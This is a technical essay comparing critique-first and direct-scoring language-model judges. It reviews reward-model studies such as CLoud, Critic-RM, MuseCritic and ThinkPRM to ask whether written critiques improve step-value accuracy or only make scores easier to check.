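# Do written critiques make step-value judgments more accurate, or only easier to check?

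## What is being compared, and what a fair test must hold fixed

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates a piece of work, usually another language model's output. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge is called a reward model when its scores steer another model, either as the reward in reinforcement learning or as the rule for picking one answer out of several. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes outcome reward models, which grade a whole output, from process reward models, which grade the intermediate steps. In mathematics, a step is a line or paragraph of a solution. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many turns in an environment such as a web browser or a code repository. For an agent, a step is usually a single action, such as a click, a search, or an edit to a file.

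Judges also differ in what they put out. A direct scorer reads the task, the history and the latest step and returns a number, with no text before it. A critique-first judge writes an assessment of the step and then gives a number conditioned on what it has written. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the direct design as

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t}))$$

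where $x$ is the task, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $f_\theta$ is a network with one numerical output and $\sigma$ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1. The critique-first design has an extra stage. The judge samples a text $z_t \sim p_\phi(z_t \mid x, s_{1:t})$ and then computes $r_t = h_\psi(x, s_{1:t}, z_t)$.

Writing a critique takes extra computing time at every step. Greater accuracy in the value estimate may justify that time, but so may letting a person check an estimate that is no more accurate than before. These are separate benefits, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

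### Step value

The number at issue is step value: the expected final success of a task after a given step, if a stated policy carries on from there. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the agent model together with its sampling settings. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the standard formula:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\left[r(u,\tau)\right]$$

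Here $s_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $u$ the instruction, $\tau$ a complete run that policy $\pi$ produces from that point, and $r$ the outcome reward, between 0 and 1. If tasks either succeed or fail, $Q$ is the probability of success.

Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so researchers usually substitute a rollout estimate, $K/N$, where $K$ is the number of successes among $N$ continuations sampled from the step. StepWiser, a judge that writes out its reasoning, trains on labels of this kind. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the true probability as a hidden variable and the samples only as evidence about it. The distinction matters in practice because the estimate is noisy. If the true value is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.16 with eight continuations and about 0.06 with fifty.

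Some pipelines discard most of the information in the rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built one version of their training labels by counting a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer. Under that rule, a step with a true value of 0.25 is labeled correct about 90% of the time, since $1-0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. A judge that reproduces these labels perfectly is therefore predicting whether any of eight continuations will succeed, which is different from the step's value.

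The words "a stated policy" in the definition matter too. As Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress*, a very capable policy can finish a problem from a useless step as easily as from a good one, so values under that policy hardly separate the two. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, add that success depends on the choice of model and inference method, and that process reward models receive neither as input. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a judge's error accordingly. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy behind the training labels, $\pi_2$ the policy that will actually carry on, $q$ the true success probability under each, and $r$ the judge's score:

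$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

A trained scorer overestimated the success rates of a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model. A critique can plausibly shrink the first bracket, but it can't shrink the second unless the judge has some idea which model will continue from that step.

### Three targets that resemble it

A step is correct if it contains no error, whether or not the attempt finally succeeds. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians mark the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions to maths problems. They stopped at the earliest because later steps become ambiguous. For example, the algebra may be valid but use a wrong value of $x$. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5 percent contained an error on grade-school problems and 51.8 percent on the hardest set. Step correctness is even less clearly defined for agents.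 Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a bad click in a web browser and undoes it with the back button.

The literature uses "process reward model" both for judges of step correctness and for judges of step value. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes the double usage in a footnote and chooses correctness. Zhang and colleagues also choose correctness, so they treat rollout estimates as a noisy stand-in for it. If the target is step value, error labels are the stand-in instead. Their results suggest that the choice matters. They trained judges on rollout labels, on labels from a prompted language model, and on human labels. At finding the first error in ProcessBench, the three scored 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5. At picking the best of eight answers (Best-of-8), the order reversed, with scores of 65.9, 65.3 and 64.9 percent. This is weak evidence, because the Best-of-8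 gaps are small and the human dataset was less than a third the size of the others, but the reversal is what one would expect if judges learn different things from the different labels.

Human preference is further from step value. Preference reward models learn from pairs of outputs in which a person picked one, commonly through the Bradley-Terry loss, which sets the probability that $u$ beats $v$ at $\sigma(f(u)-f(v))$. This probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it, and a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent probability.

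Another quantity is progress so far, meaning how much of the task is already complete. Progress can be high when the chance of success has fallen, as when an agent fills in nine fields of a ten-field form and then loses its login. A step can also look like a retreat but be necessary. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent has to log in before it can post a comment, so it must leave the page where the comment goes. Both they and Setlur and colleagues use the word "progress" for a different quantity, the advantage $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$, where $V^\pi$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions that the policy might take. The advantage is the change in the chance of success that a step brings about, and it can be computed from step values but not from how much of the task is complete.

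### A true critique with a wrong score

Suppose an agent has to order a particular rain jacket in size M from a web shop, and on its fifth step it mistakenly puts size L in the basket. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The basket page displays the size, and the agent usually rereads that page before paying. When its developers sample many continuations from this point, 70 percent end with the right jacket in the right size, so the step value is 0.7.

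A critique-first judge writes that the agent selected L although the instruction asked for M, and scores the step 0.2. A direct scorer returns 0.65 and nothing else. The squared errors are

$$(0.2-0.7)^2 = 0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.65-0.7)^2 = 0.0025$$

so the judge with the better account of the step has a hundred times the error. Its critique is true, specific and easy to verify. The trouble is the leap from "this step contains a mistake" to "this task will probably fail", a leap that nothing in the critique supports.

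If the target were step correctness, with scores below 0.5 counting as "wrong", the result would reverse, because the critique-first judge catches the mistake and the direct scorer misses it. The result would also reverse if a weaker agent took over, one that seldom rereads its basket and succeeds from here only 20 percent of the time, because the critique-first judge's score of 0.2 would then be exactly right. A better critique might also have noted that the size is visible on the next page, and led to a score near 0.7. The example is therefore a reason to measure the truth of the critique and the accuracy of the score separately, not an argument against writing critiques.

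### Why writing could help at all

It is not obvious that it should. Call the judge's input $X$ (task, history, step), the eventual outcome $Y$, and the critique $Z$. If the judge samples $Z$ from $X$ alone, with only its own random numbers to add, then $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$:

$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x), \qquad I(Y;Z \mid X)=0$$

The critique contains no information about the outcome that wasn't already in the input. This is closely related to the data processing inequality, the theorem that computing on data cannot increase its information about anything else. A predictor with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of these probabilities could predict just as accurately without the critiques.

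Real judges are not like that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace Shannon's measure of information with one that depends on who is doing the predicting. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that a limited observer can use, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves when it sees $X$. The usable information is the improvement over seeing nothing:

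$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Their example is an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computation could convert the plain text into the encrypted text and back, so both carry the same Shannon information about any label. An ordinary text classifier can predict the label from the plain text but barely from the encrypted text. Decryption therefore creates a lot of usable information without adding Shannon information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a newer, similar theory in which computation also creates information for an observer with limited computing power.

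A critique could do something similar for a judge. A judge that must answer at once has a fixed amount of computation in which to identify the wrong size, take into account that the basket page shows it, and estimate how often this agent checks that page. Writing a critique lets the judge work through these steps one after another and reread its earlier results.

A written critique is not guaranteed to make a judge more accurate. Xu and colleagues define usable information through the best predictor in a family, and they require the family to include the option of ignoring the extra input, so their quantity is never negative. An actual judge has no such safeguard because it conditions on whatever it wrote, and a paragraph about the wrong size may lower the score to 0.2. Sampling also adds noise, since two runs can produce different critiques and different scores for the same step.

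The independence argument no longer holds once the critique draws on anything besides $X$. A judge that runs the agent's code, opens the basket page or queries a search engine learns something about $Y$ that the input did not contain. Wu lists compilers and interactive systems among the sources of reward signals, and the survey by Zheng and colleagues describes RetrievalPRM, a step judge that retrieves outside material. Any gain in these cases may come from the added information rather than from writing a critique. The same is true of a critic with access to later steps or to the reference answer, which is a less legitimate advantage. A critique by a larger model is harder to classify, because it contains no new facts about the particular task but may well carry general knowledge that the smaller scorer lacks.

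Some of a step's value may be hard to judge from the text, even with extra computation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations at each step of models' maths solutions to measure how much the step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks expressing doubt about the model's own work read almost alike, but one raised the chance from about 52 to about 94 percent while the other left it unchanged.

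The argument from computation does not require that a person be able to read $Z$. Many recent models generate private "thinking" tokens before they answer, and Du and colleagues cite the view that such text is best understood as "externalized computational state", not communication. A critique, by contrast, addresses a reader and should name strengths and flaws that the reader can check. One text can do both jobs, and a judge can produce both kinds of text, so it matters which kind an experiment removes. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares small Qwen3 models with and without thinking on RewardBench, a benchmark of whole answers, and finds the thinking judges more accurate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) changes the prompt to remove the judges' written explanations and measures whether each judge's verdicts are consistent with each other.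 Consistency mostly fell, but on hard items a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly. Neither experiment concerns step value.

### Four routes to a gain, and a design that separates some of them

If a critique-first judge predicts step value better than a direct scorer, the cause might be computation at scoring time, as above. In that case, the gain disappears when the judge scores without writing a critique.

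It might instead be extra supervision. Developers often train these judges on reference critiques from people or from a stronger model. The survey of process reward models gives a plausible joint loss for this:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\phi(z_t^{*} \mid x, s_{1:t}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(r_t, y_t)$$

The first term rewards the judge for reproducing the reference critique $z_t^*$. The second, a binary cross-entropy, rewards it for matching the step's label $y_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A direct scorer trained only on labels gets less supervision than this judge, because each label is a single number and the reference critique adds a paragraph from a teacher that may have had information about why the step received that label.

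Training a model to write critiques may also change its internal features so that it scores steps more accurately even when it writes no critique. This could happen even if the model wrote the training critiques itself, without a teacher.

The readout, the rule that turns a judge's output into a number, often changes along with the writing. Direct scorers tend to have a numerical output layer, while many critique-first judges take their score from the relative probability of the words "yes" and "no". Suppose a judge of the jacket step gives "yes" 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. With the same weights and text, reading out the probability yields 0.7, the step's true value, while reading out the likelier word yields 1, a squared error of 0.09.

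A two-by-two design separates some of these factors. It uses one base model, one set of steps with one set of rollout estimates, and one readout. One copy of the model trains on the value labels only, and another trains on the same labels plus critiques. Each copy then scores the test steps twice, once directly and once after writing. The table below shows invented mean squared errors, where lower is better.

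| Training | Scores directly | Writes, then scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value labels only | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| Value labels and critiques | 0.045 | 0.043 |

In these figures, the reduction from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one is 0.017, but 0.015 of that is already there when the critique-trained judge writes nothing. Comparing only those two cells would therefore credit written critiques with too much. Moving from right to left within a row is a rationale ablation, which removes the text and keeps the rest of the judge as equal as possible. Moving down a column mixes the teacher's contribution with the effect of learning to critique, and separating those takes a further copy that trains on its own critiques. Training for the judge in the bottom-left cell should include direct scoring, because a model that has only ever scored after writing may do badly when forced to answer at once,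 regardless of the worth of critiques. A stricter test would also give the direct scorer an equal computing budget, for example by averaging several scorers.

Du and colleagues ran a comparison that falls outside this grid. They prompted Qwen models in thinking mode to rate how much each step mattered, and they fine-tuned the same models, with a numerical output layer, on rollout estimates. The task was to pick out the rare steps that clearly shifted the model's chance of reaching the final answer it had given, right or wrong. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance was about 0.02. The best prompted judge reached about 0.065. The fine-tuned scorers reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended wrong, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those that ended right. Because the prompted judges had no training on value labels, the fine-tuned scorers'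 advantage could come from that training, from scoring directly instead of writing first, or from both.

### Measures of accuracy and of legibility

Classification accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's label matches the reference label. It makes a judge that always gives the more common label look better than it is, so ProcessBench uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$ of the accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions and the accuracy $b$ on clean ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one judge was right on 95.0 percent of the clean solutions in the hardest set and 4.0 percent of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. Elsewhere, F1 usually combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that get flagged. Accuracy and F1 both need a yes-or-no target, so they apply to step value only after someone picks a threshold.

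Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the step with the higher value gets the higher score, is enough for choosing among candidates. A judge ranks a pair correctly if it scores the size mistake 0.2 and a flawless alternative 0.4, even though the alternative's value is 0.9. Park and colleagues note that any monotonic transformation of the true probabilities preserves the ranking but changes the calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. An agent deciding whether to stop and ask for help needs the probabilities themselves.

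The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and result, is sensitive to both. When the results are rollout estimates, its expected value for a single step with true value $q$ and score $r$ is

$$(r-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}$$

With a single observed outcome ($N=1$), the second term for the jacket step is 0.21, so the two judges score 0.46 and 0.2125 instead of 0.25 and 0.0025. The gap is the same, but the ratio falls from 100 to about 2. Differences in Brier score are therefore more informative than ratios. Calibration on its own is a poor guide. A scorer that returns the dataset average for every step is perfectly calibrated by the common binned measure, expected calibration error, but does not distinguish between steps.

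None of these numbers involves a reader. To measure legibility, an experimenter has to give people the judge's verdicts with and without the text, then count how many of the judge's errors they find, how many sound judgments they wrongly reject, and how long they take. A long list of plausible complaints might help people find more errors but also make them slower and more likely to reject sound judgments. In the jacket example, a reviewer can confirm the wrong size in seconds and then ask whether 0.2 makes sense for an agent that rereads its basket. With only the bare 0.65, the reviewer has to redo the whole judgment. The critique is much easier to check, even though its score is much less accurate. The reviewer still shouldn't assume that the wrong size produced the 0.2. Whether the written reasons are the ones behind the score is a question of faithfulness, which needs separate tests,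 such as R-Align's search for right verdicts with the wrong reasons.

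## Critique-out-Loud: reward models that write before they score

Prompted judges already wrote out their reasons before 2024, but they were generally worse at picking the better of two answers than trained reward models, which wrote nothing. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, August 2024) combined the two approaches. Its reward model, CLoud, reads a user's prompt and an assistant's answer, writes a critique of the answer, and then computes a score from all three texts. Later reward models that write a critique first, such as Critic-RM (November 2024) and MuseCritic (August 2026), build on it.

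CLoud and these successors judge whole answers, or in one case whole songs. Their targets are human or machine preferences and ratings, and none of the experiments measures step value. The experiments are still relevant because they compare critique-first judges with direct scorers under fairly similar conditions, and one tests what happens when a judge trained to write critiques scores without writing one.

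### How CLoud learns to write and score

To build a classic reward model, developers take a language model and swap its word-predicting output layer for a small "reward head" that outputs one number. The training data are pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, of which $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

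CLoud also has a reward head, but it keeps the word-predicting layer. Ankner and colleagues started from Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the training data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct picked the better one. The 405B model also wrote a separate critique of each answer. It was instructed to look for good and bad points and not to give a number.

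Training then had three stages. The model first learned to imitate the 405B model's critiques. Next, it wrote its own critique $\hat{c}$ of every answer in the training set, and these replaced the teacher's. Finally, the researchers added the reward head and trained the whole model on a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CLoud} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,\hat{c}^+)-r(x,y^-,\hat{c}^-)\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT}$$

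The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that the score now also depends on the critique. $\mathcal{L}_{SFT}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the critiques, and $\lambda$ (between 0.75 and 1.25 in the paper's trials) sets its weight. The SFT loss is meant to preserve the model's ability to write critiques and stop it from overfitting to the scores.

The middle stage replaces the 405B model's critiques with CLoud's own, even though CLoud is the weaker model, because the head has to work from CLoud's critiques when CLoud is in use. A head trained only on the 405B model's critiques would then be given an unfamiliar kind of text.

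### A clear gain in ranking, a small one in choosing answers

For comparison, the researchers trained classic reward models from the same starting models on the same preference pairs, tuning the learning rate and training length separately for each kind. They tested both kinds on RewardBench, which has 2,985 examples, each with two answers, and checks whether a model scores the better one higher. CLoud's average accuracy was higher than the classic models' by 4.65 percentage points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B. CLoud led in all four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and the 8B CLoud model scored higher than the 70B classic model on chat and safety.

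The advantage shrank when the scores were used to pick an answer. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult, open-ended user requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote sixteen answers to each request, the reward model chose one, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct compared it with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choosing with CLoud instead of the classic model raised the win rate by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. The 405B judge had also labeled the training pairs and written the teacher critiques. If that overlap favored either reward model, it should have favored CLoud, which had seen much more of the judge's output, so the small gain is a little disappointing.

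Ankner and colleagues also trained a version of CLoud that skipped the middle stage, so that its reward head learned from the teacher's critiques. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B, and the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56. Subtracting these losses from the gains above places both versions relative to the classic reward model, in percentage points:

| Critiques used to train the head | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16, 8B | Best-of-16, 70B |
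|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| The teacher's | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

In three of the four comparisons, the version trained on the teacher's critiques did worse than a reward model that writes no critiques, even though it had learned from the same teacher and wrote a critique before every score. Learning from the teacher and writing critiques are therefore not enough if the reward head hasn't learned to score from the kind of critique it will get.

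In another experiment, the model wrote up to sixteen critiques of the same answer, and the researchers averaged the resulting scores. This improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. It did not help in most other categories, or on ArenaHard. Averaging mainly removes random differences between critiques, so the small gain suggests that most of CLoud's errors are shared across its critiques.

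The gain also depended on the length of the answer. Among the reasoning examples, only answers of one or two sentences benefited consistently from more critiques. For longer answers, accuracy declined beyond eight critiques. This isn't encouraging for judges of agents, whose histories are usually far longer.

### A false critique with the right ranking

One of Ankner and colleagues' sample problems is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but the rejected solution makes a sign error and gets −1. The 70B CLoud model wrote that this final answer "is correct", and the 8B model wrote that −1 was "the only valid solution".

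Both models nevertheless ranked the two solutions correctly. The 70B model gave the right one 0.0193 and the wrong one 0.0046, and the 8B model gave them 0.0027 and −0.0149. The reward head has access to the answer as well as the critique, so its scores may reflect an error that the critique missed, or something irrelevant, such as the tidier layout of the correct solution. Either way, someone who used the critique to check the score would have reached the wrong answer to the problem. Training critiques to match human reasons, as R-Align does, is one response to cases like this.

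The 70B model's scores for the two solutions differ by only 0.0147. If the printed scores are the raw outputs of the head, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of $\sigma(0.0147)\approx 0.504$ that the correct solution is better. RewardBench counts this as a full success because it checks only the order of the scores. In this example, a false critique comes with correctly ordered scores, the reverse of a true critique with a bad score. Two sample problems, one of them about a video game, can't show how often this happens.

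### Whether the writing causes the gain

Ankner and colleagues attribute the improvement to explicit reasoning, meaning the extra computation that writing allows. Their results are consistent with this, but the two kinds of model also differed in their training.

The classic model trains only on which answer in each pair the 405B model preferred, while CLoud also trains on two detailed critiques per pair, written by the 405B model. Since the same model produced the labels and the critiques, the critiques probably contain many of the reasons behind the labels.

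The CLoud experiments cover two opposite cells of the two-by-two design. One model trains on labels alone and scores directly, and the other trains on labels and critiques and writes a critique before it scores. The experiments don't include a model that trains on both labels and critiques but scores directly, so they can't separate the effect of writing critiques from the effect of training on them.

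The joint loss is another difference. Its second term keeps training the model as a language model, which may reduce overfitting whatever the text is about. Ankner and colleagues cite an earlier method that keeps a reward model's word-predicting layer only for this purpose. The readout is not a likely explanation, because both of their models produce the score with a numerical head.

Extra supervision could still be the cause, even though the version trained on the teacher's critiques had that supervision and mostly did worse than the classic model. That version's head had to score from text unlike anything in its training, which could easily have hidden a benefit.

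### Critic-RM: critiques without a stronger teacher

One way to weaken the confound is to train without a separate teacher model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, built Critic-RM from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and had the same model write all the training critiques. It wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped every pair in which the preferred answer did not get the higher average grade. In one version, the model then merged each answer's remaining critiques into summaries. In another, it ranked them and the researchers kept the best two. They trained for two passes through the data, first on critiques alone and then with a gradual shift toward preferences. Accuracy fell when they reversed that order or kept the balance between the critique and preference losses constant.

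Yu and colleagues report gains of 3.7 to 7.3 percent, but the upper figure comes from a comparison with a prompted Llama-3.1-405B judge. Against a standard reward model trained on the same preference data, the relative gain is 3.7 to 4.7 percent. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.4 percent to 89.6 percent with summarized critiques (3.2 points) and to 90.5 percent with ranked ones (4.1 points).

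No stronger model was involved, so this gain can't come from a teacher's superior knowledge. Yu and colleagues did not test a model that trains on critiques but scores without writing them, so the gain could still come from learning to write critiques rather than from writing them at scoring time. Filtering out noisy pairs also improved the standard reward model, so cleaner data may account for some of the margin.

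Critiques also improved accuracy more on safety than on reasoning. Safety accuracy rose from 83.8 to over 94 percent with either kind of critique, while reasoning accuracy rose from 88.0 to 88.9 with summaries and 90.6 with ranking. But if writing helps mainly by giving the judge room to work through a problem, as in the computation argument, reasoning tasks should have gained the most. The critique prompts may partly explain the difference. Yu and colleagues tailored them to the type of task and included things to check, guidance that a plain reward model presumably doesn't get.

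The same researchers re-implemented CLoud with their own data and starting model. It scored 87.6 percent, only 1.2 points above the standard reward model, compared with a gain of 5.84 points in the original experiment. The gain was probably smaller because they started with a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, while the original experiment used one that had only been pretrained. The gain also depended on the amount of preference data. With a tenth of the data, the standard model fell to 81.5 percent and CLoud only to 85.9, a gap of 4.4 points. This is consistent with critiques partly substituting for missing labels, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from writing them, since learning to score an answer from a critique may take fewer examples than learning to judge the answer directly.

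Yu and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were useful to a reader, in this case another language model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used them to revise answers to reasoning problems. After revision, 74.3 percent of the answers were correct with critiques from Critic-RM's summary version, compared with 69.6 percent with CLoud's.

### Critiques written by another model

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had an outside language model write the critiques in both training and testing, while the reward model only read them and scored. They tried six critics and three starting models, with 5,000 human-labeled preference pairs. This setup can't show whether a judge benefits from writing its own critiques, but it shows how much depends on their quality.

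The effect of critiques depends a great deal on which model writes them. Starting from Llama-2-7B, a reward model without critiques got 54.5 percent of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo it got 75.0 percent, and with critiques by the small Llama-2-7B-Chat it got 43.1 percent, which is below chance. The weak critiques also lowered accuracy on safety from 60.0 to 38.8 percent. They raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 20.1 to 56.7 percent, but a baseline so far below chance mostly reflects how unreliable reward models are after training on only 5,000 pairs.

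Good critiques could also lower accuracy. Cohere's Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data. As a reward model without critiques, it got 90.3 percent of the reasoning pairs right. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo reduced this to 87.1 percent, and critiques by the larger Command R+ reduced it to 72.8 percent. Of the four RewardBench categories, only hard chat improved with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The reward models evidently didn't learn to disregard unhelpful text from 5,000 examples, though in principle a reward model could.

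Here too, critiques helped less as the amount of preference data grew. With a 35B base model, Command R+ critiques gave a clear advantage at 5,000 pairs, but most of it was gone by 200,000. GPT-4's critiques helped much more. Training on 5,000 pairs with them worked better than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques, and Ye and colleagues estimate from this that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs.

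Ye and colleagues tested whether the critiques simply pass on the critic's knowledge by prompting Command R+ to grade the test answers itself, from 0 to 10. It got 6.7 percent of the reasoning pairs right, or 36.9 percent if it wrote a critique first, while the reward models that read its critiques got between 70 and 81 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques do more than transfer knowledge.

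The conclusion may be true, but this baseline is weak evidence for it. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a score of 6.7 percent. A pair counted as correct only if the preferred answer got a strictly higher grade. With only eleven grades available, Command R+ most likely gave both answers the same grade in most pairs. If so, writing a critique helped mainly by breaking ties. A finer-grained score, such as the average grade weighted by the model's probability for each grade, might have helped just as much.

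### Training on critiques, then leaving them out

*MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the CLoud experiments lack, but for music. The model rates a complete song from its audio, scoring five qualities, including coherence and memorability, from 1 to 5. The target is the average rating by human experts.

Training follows the CLoud recipe. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the teacher critiques with access to the expert ratings, so the critiques contain information about the right scores. An audio model with 8 billion parameters learned to write similar critiques, wrote its own for all 2,199 training songs, and then learned to predict the ratings from each song and its critique.

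One variant had the same critique training but wrote no critiques afterwards, either while it learned to predict ratings or when it scored new songs. Another skipped the critique training and wrote critiques with the abilities it already had. No variant was trained on ratings alone and scored songs directly. The closest match is a regression model with a different architecture, which Zhuang and colleagues trained on the same songs. The table gives the mean squared error on 200 test songs (lower is better), followed by the rank correlation with the experts (higher is better), averaged over the five qualities.

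| Training | Scores directly | Writes, then scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.288 / 0.853 (different architecture) | 0.754 / 0.666 |
| Ratings and critiques | 0.501 / 0.883 | 0.232 / 0.884 |

The bottom row is the rationale ablation. Once the model had trained on critiques, writing them made practically no difference to how well it ranked songs (0.883 against 0.884), but it cut the squared error by more than half. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the smaller error to the range of the scores. Without critiques, the model's predictions bunched near the top of the scale, while with critiques they were spread out much like the experts' ratings.

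An error of that kind is easy to repair. If a scorer's outputs have a linear correlation of $\rho$ with the ratings $y$, the lowest squared error that any straight-line rescaling of the outputs can achieve is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

The average correlation was 0.905 without critiques and 0.907 with them. If we use the full model's errors to bound the variance of the ratings for each of the five qualities, the best rescaling would cut the direct variant's error on these songs from 0.501 to 0.24 or less. Rescaling with two numbers per quality, fitted to a handful of rated songs, could therefore have produced nearly all of the apparent benefit of writing critiques.

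The direct variant's need for such a correction is odd, because it trained on squared error, which penalizes a wrong scale, and the plain regression model had no similar trouble. All the variants used the same training settings and a single random seed, so the settings may just have suited the full model better. A judge that gets its scale right without further fitting would be useful for step value, where the number itself matters and not only the order. But it is hard to tell from one run whether writing a critique reliably improves the scale.

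The model in the top row, which wrote critiques without having learned how, was the worst of the four by a wide margin. A separate variant whose head trained on Gemini's critiques also did badly, with an error of 0.548 and a rank correlation of 0.759, which repeats the CLoud finding in music. The reason here may go beyond a difference in style. Gemini knew the ratings when it wrote, so its critiques were a more reliable guide to the score than any the model could write about a new song.

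The full model does use its critiques. When the researchers gave it a song with a critique of a different song, the average rank correlation dropped from 0.884 to between 0.77 and 0.82. This is compatible with the ablation, because a model that has learned to rely on critiques does worse when the critique is wrong, but a model trained without them can learn to get the same information from the music.

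There is some evidence that the version that writes critiques is the better training signal. Zhuang and colleagues used each version as the reward in reinforcement learning for a small song generator, then rated songs from 100 prompts with two automatic evaluators. The generator trained with critiques scored higher on all nine measures, but by at most 0.08 points.

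## ThinkPRM: a step checker that reasons, against a classifier on the same base model

Unlike CLoud and its successors, ThinkPRM judges individual steps. It reads a maths solution, writes out its reasoning about each step, and then gives a score. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared it with a classifier that writes nothing, which they trained from the same base model. Both judges learn from steps that people have labelled right or wrong, so they learn to predict step correctness rather than step value. Some of the tests still come close to measuring step value, because they use the scores to decide which unfinished solution to continue.

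### How ThinkPRM is made

The base models are reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering. The two main ones are the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen. Without further training, they judged solutions unreliably. The 14B model gave no usable verdict on 13 to 19 percent of solutions, and the 1.5B model gave none on more than half. Sometimes a model repeated the same calculation until it reached the length limit, and sometimes it tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution given.

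A little training fixed most of this. Khalifa and colleagues had a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, critique model-written solutions to competition maths problems and mark each step correct or incorrect. The solutions came from PRM800K, a public dataset in which humans had labelled the steps. They kept a critique, which they called a "verification chain", only if all its step verdicts matched the human labels, its format was right and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). They stopped at 1,000 chains, which contain 8,099 step verdicts. Fine-tuning the 14B model on these took an hour and a half on one GPU.

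To score a solution, ThinkPRM writes a chain, the software appends the question "Is the solution correct?", and the score is

$$r=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

In one example, ThinkPRM checks a solution in which cutting a small cube from the corner of a 4 by 2 by 2 block leaves the surface area at 40. Its written reasoning recomputes the original area, checks whether the cut changes it, finds that three faces disappear and three new ones appear, and marks every step correct. A person can follow this reasoning, which Khalifa and colleagues count as an advantage, but they did not test whether readers catch more of ThinkPRM's errors when they can see the reasoning.

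### What a ProcessBench score measures

In ProcessBench, a judge has to give the number of the step that mathematicians marked as the first error, or −1 if they found none. Zheng and colleagues took solutions from twelve models and kept a solution only if three mathematicians, out of at most five consulted, agreed on the label. This discarded about 30 percent of the solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many cases that are hard even for people. A classifier scores every step and answers with the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

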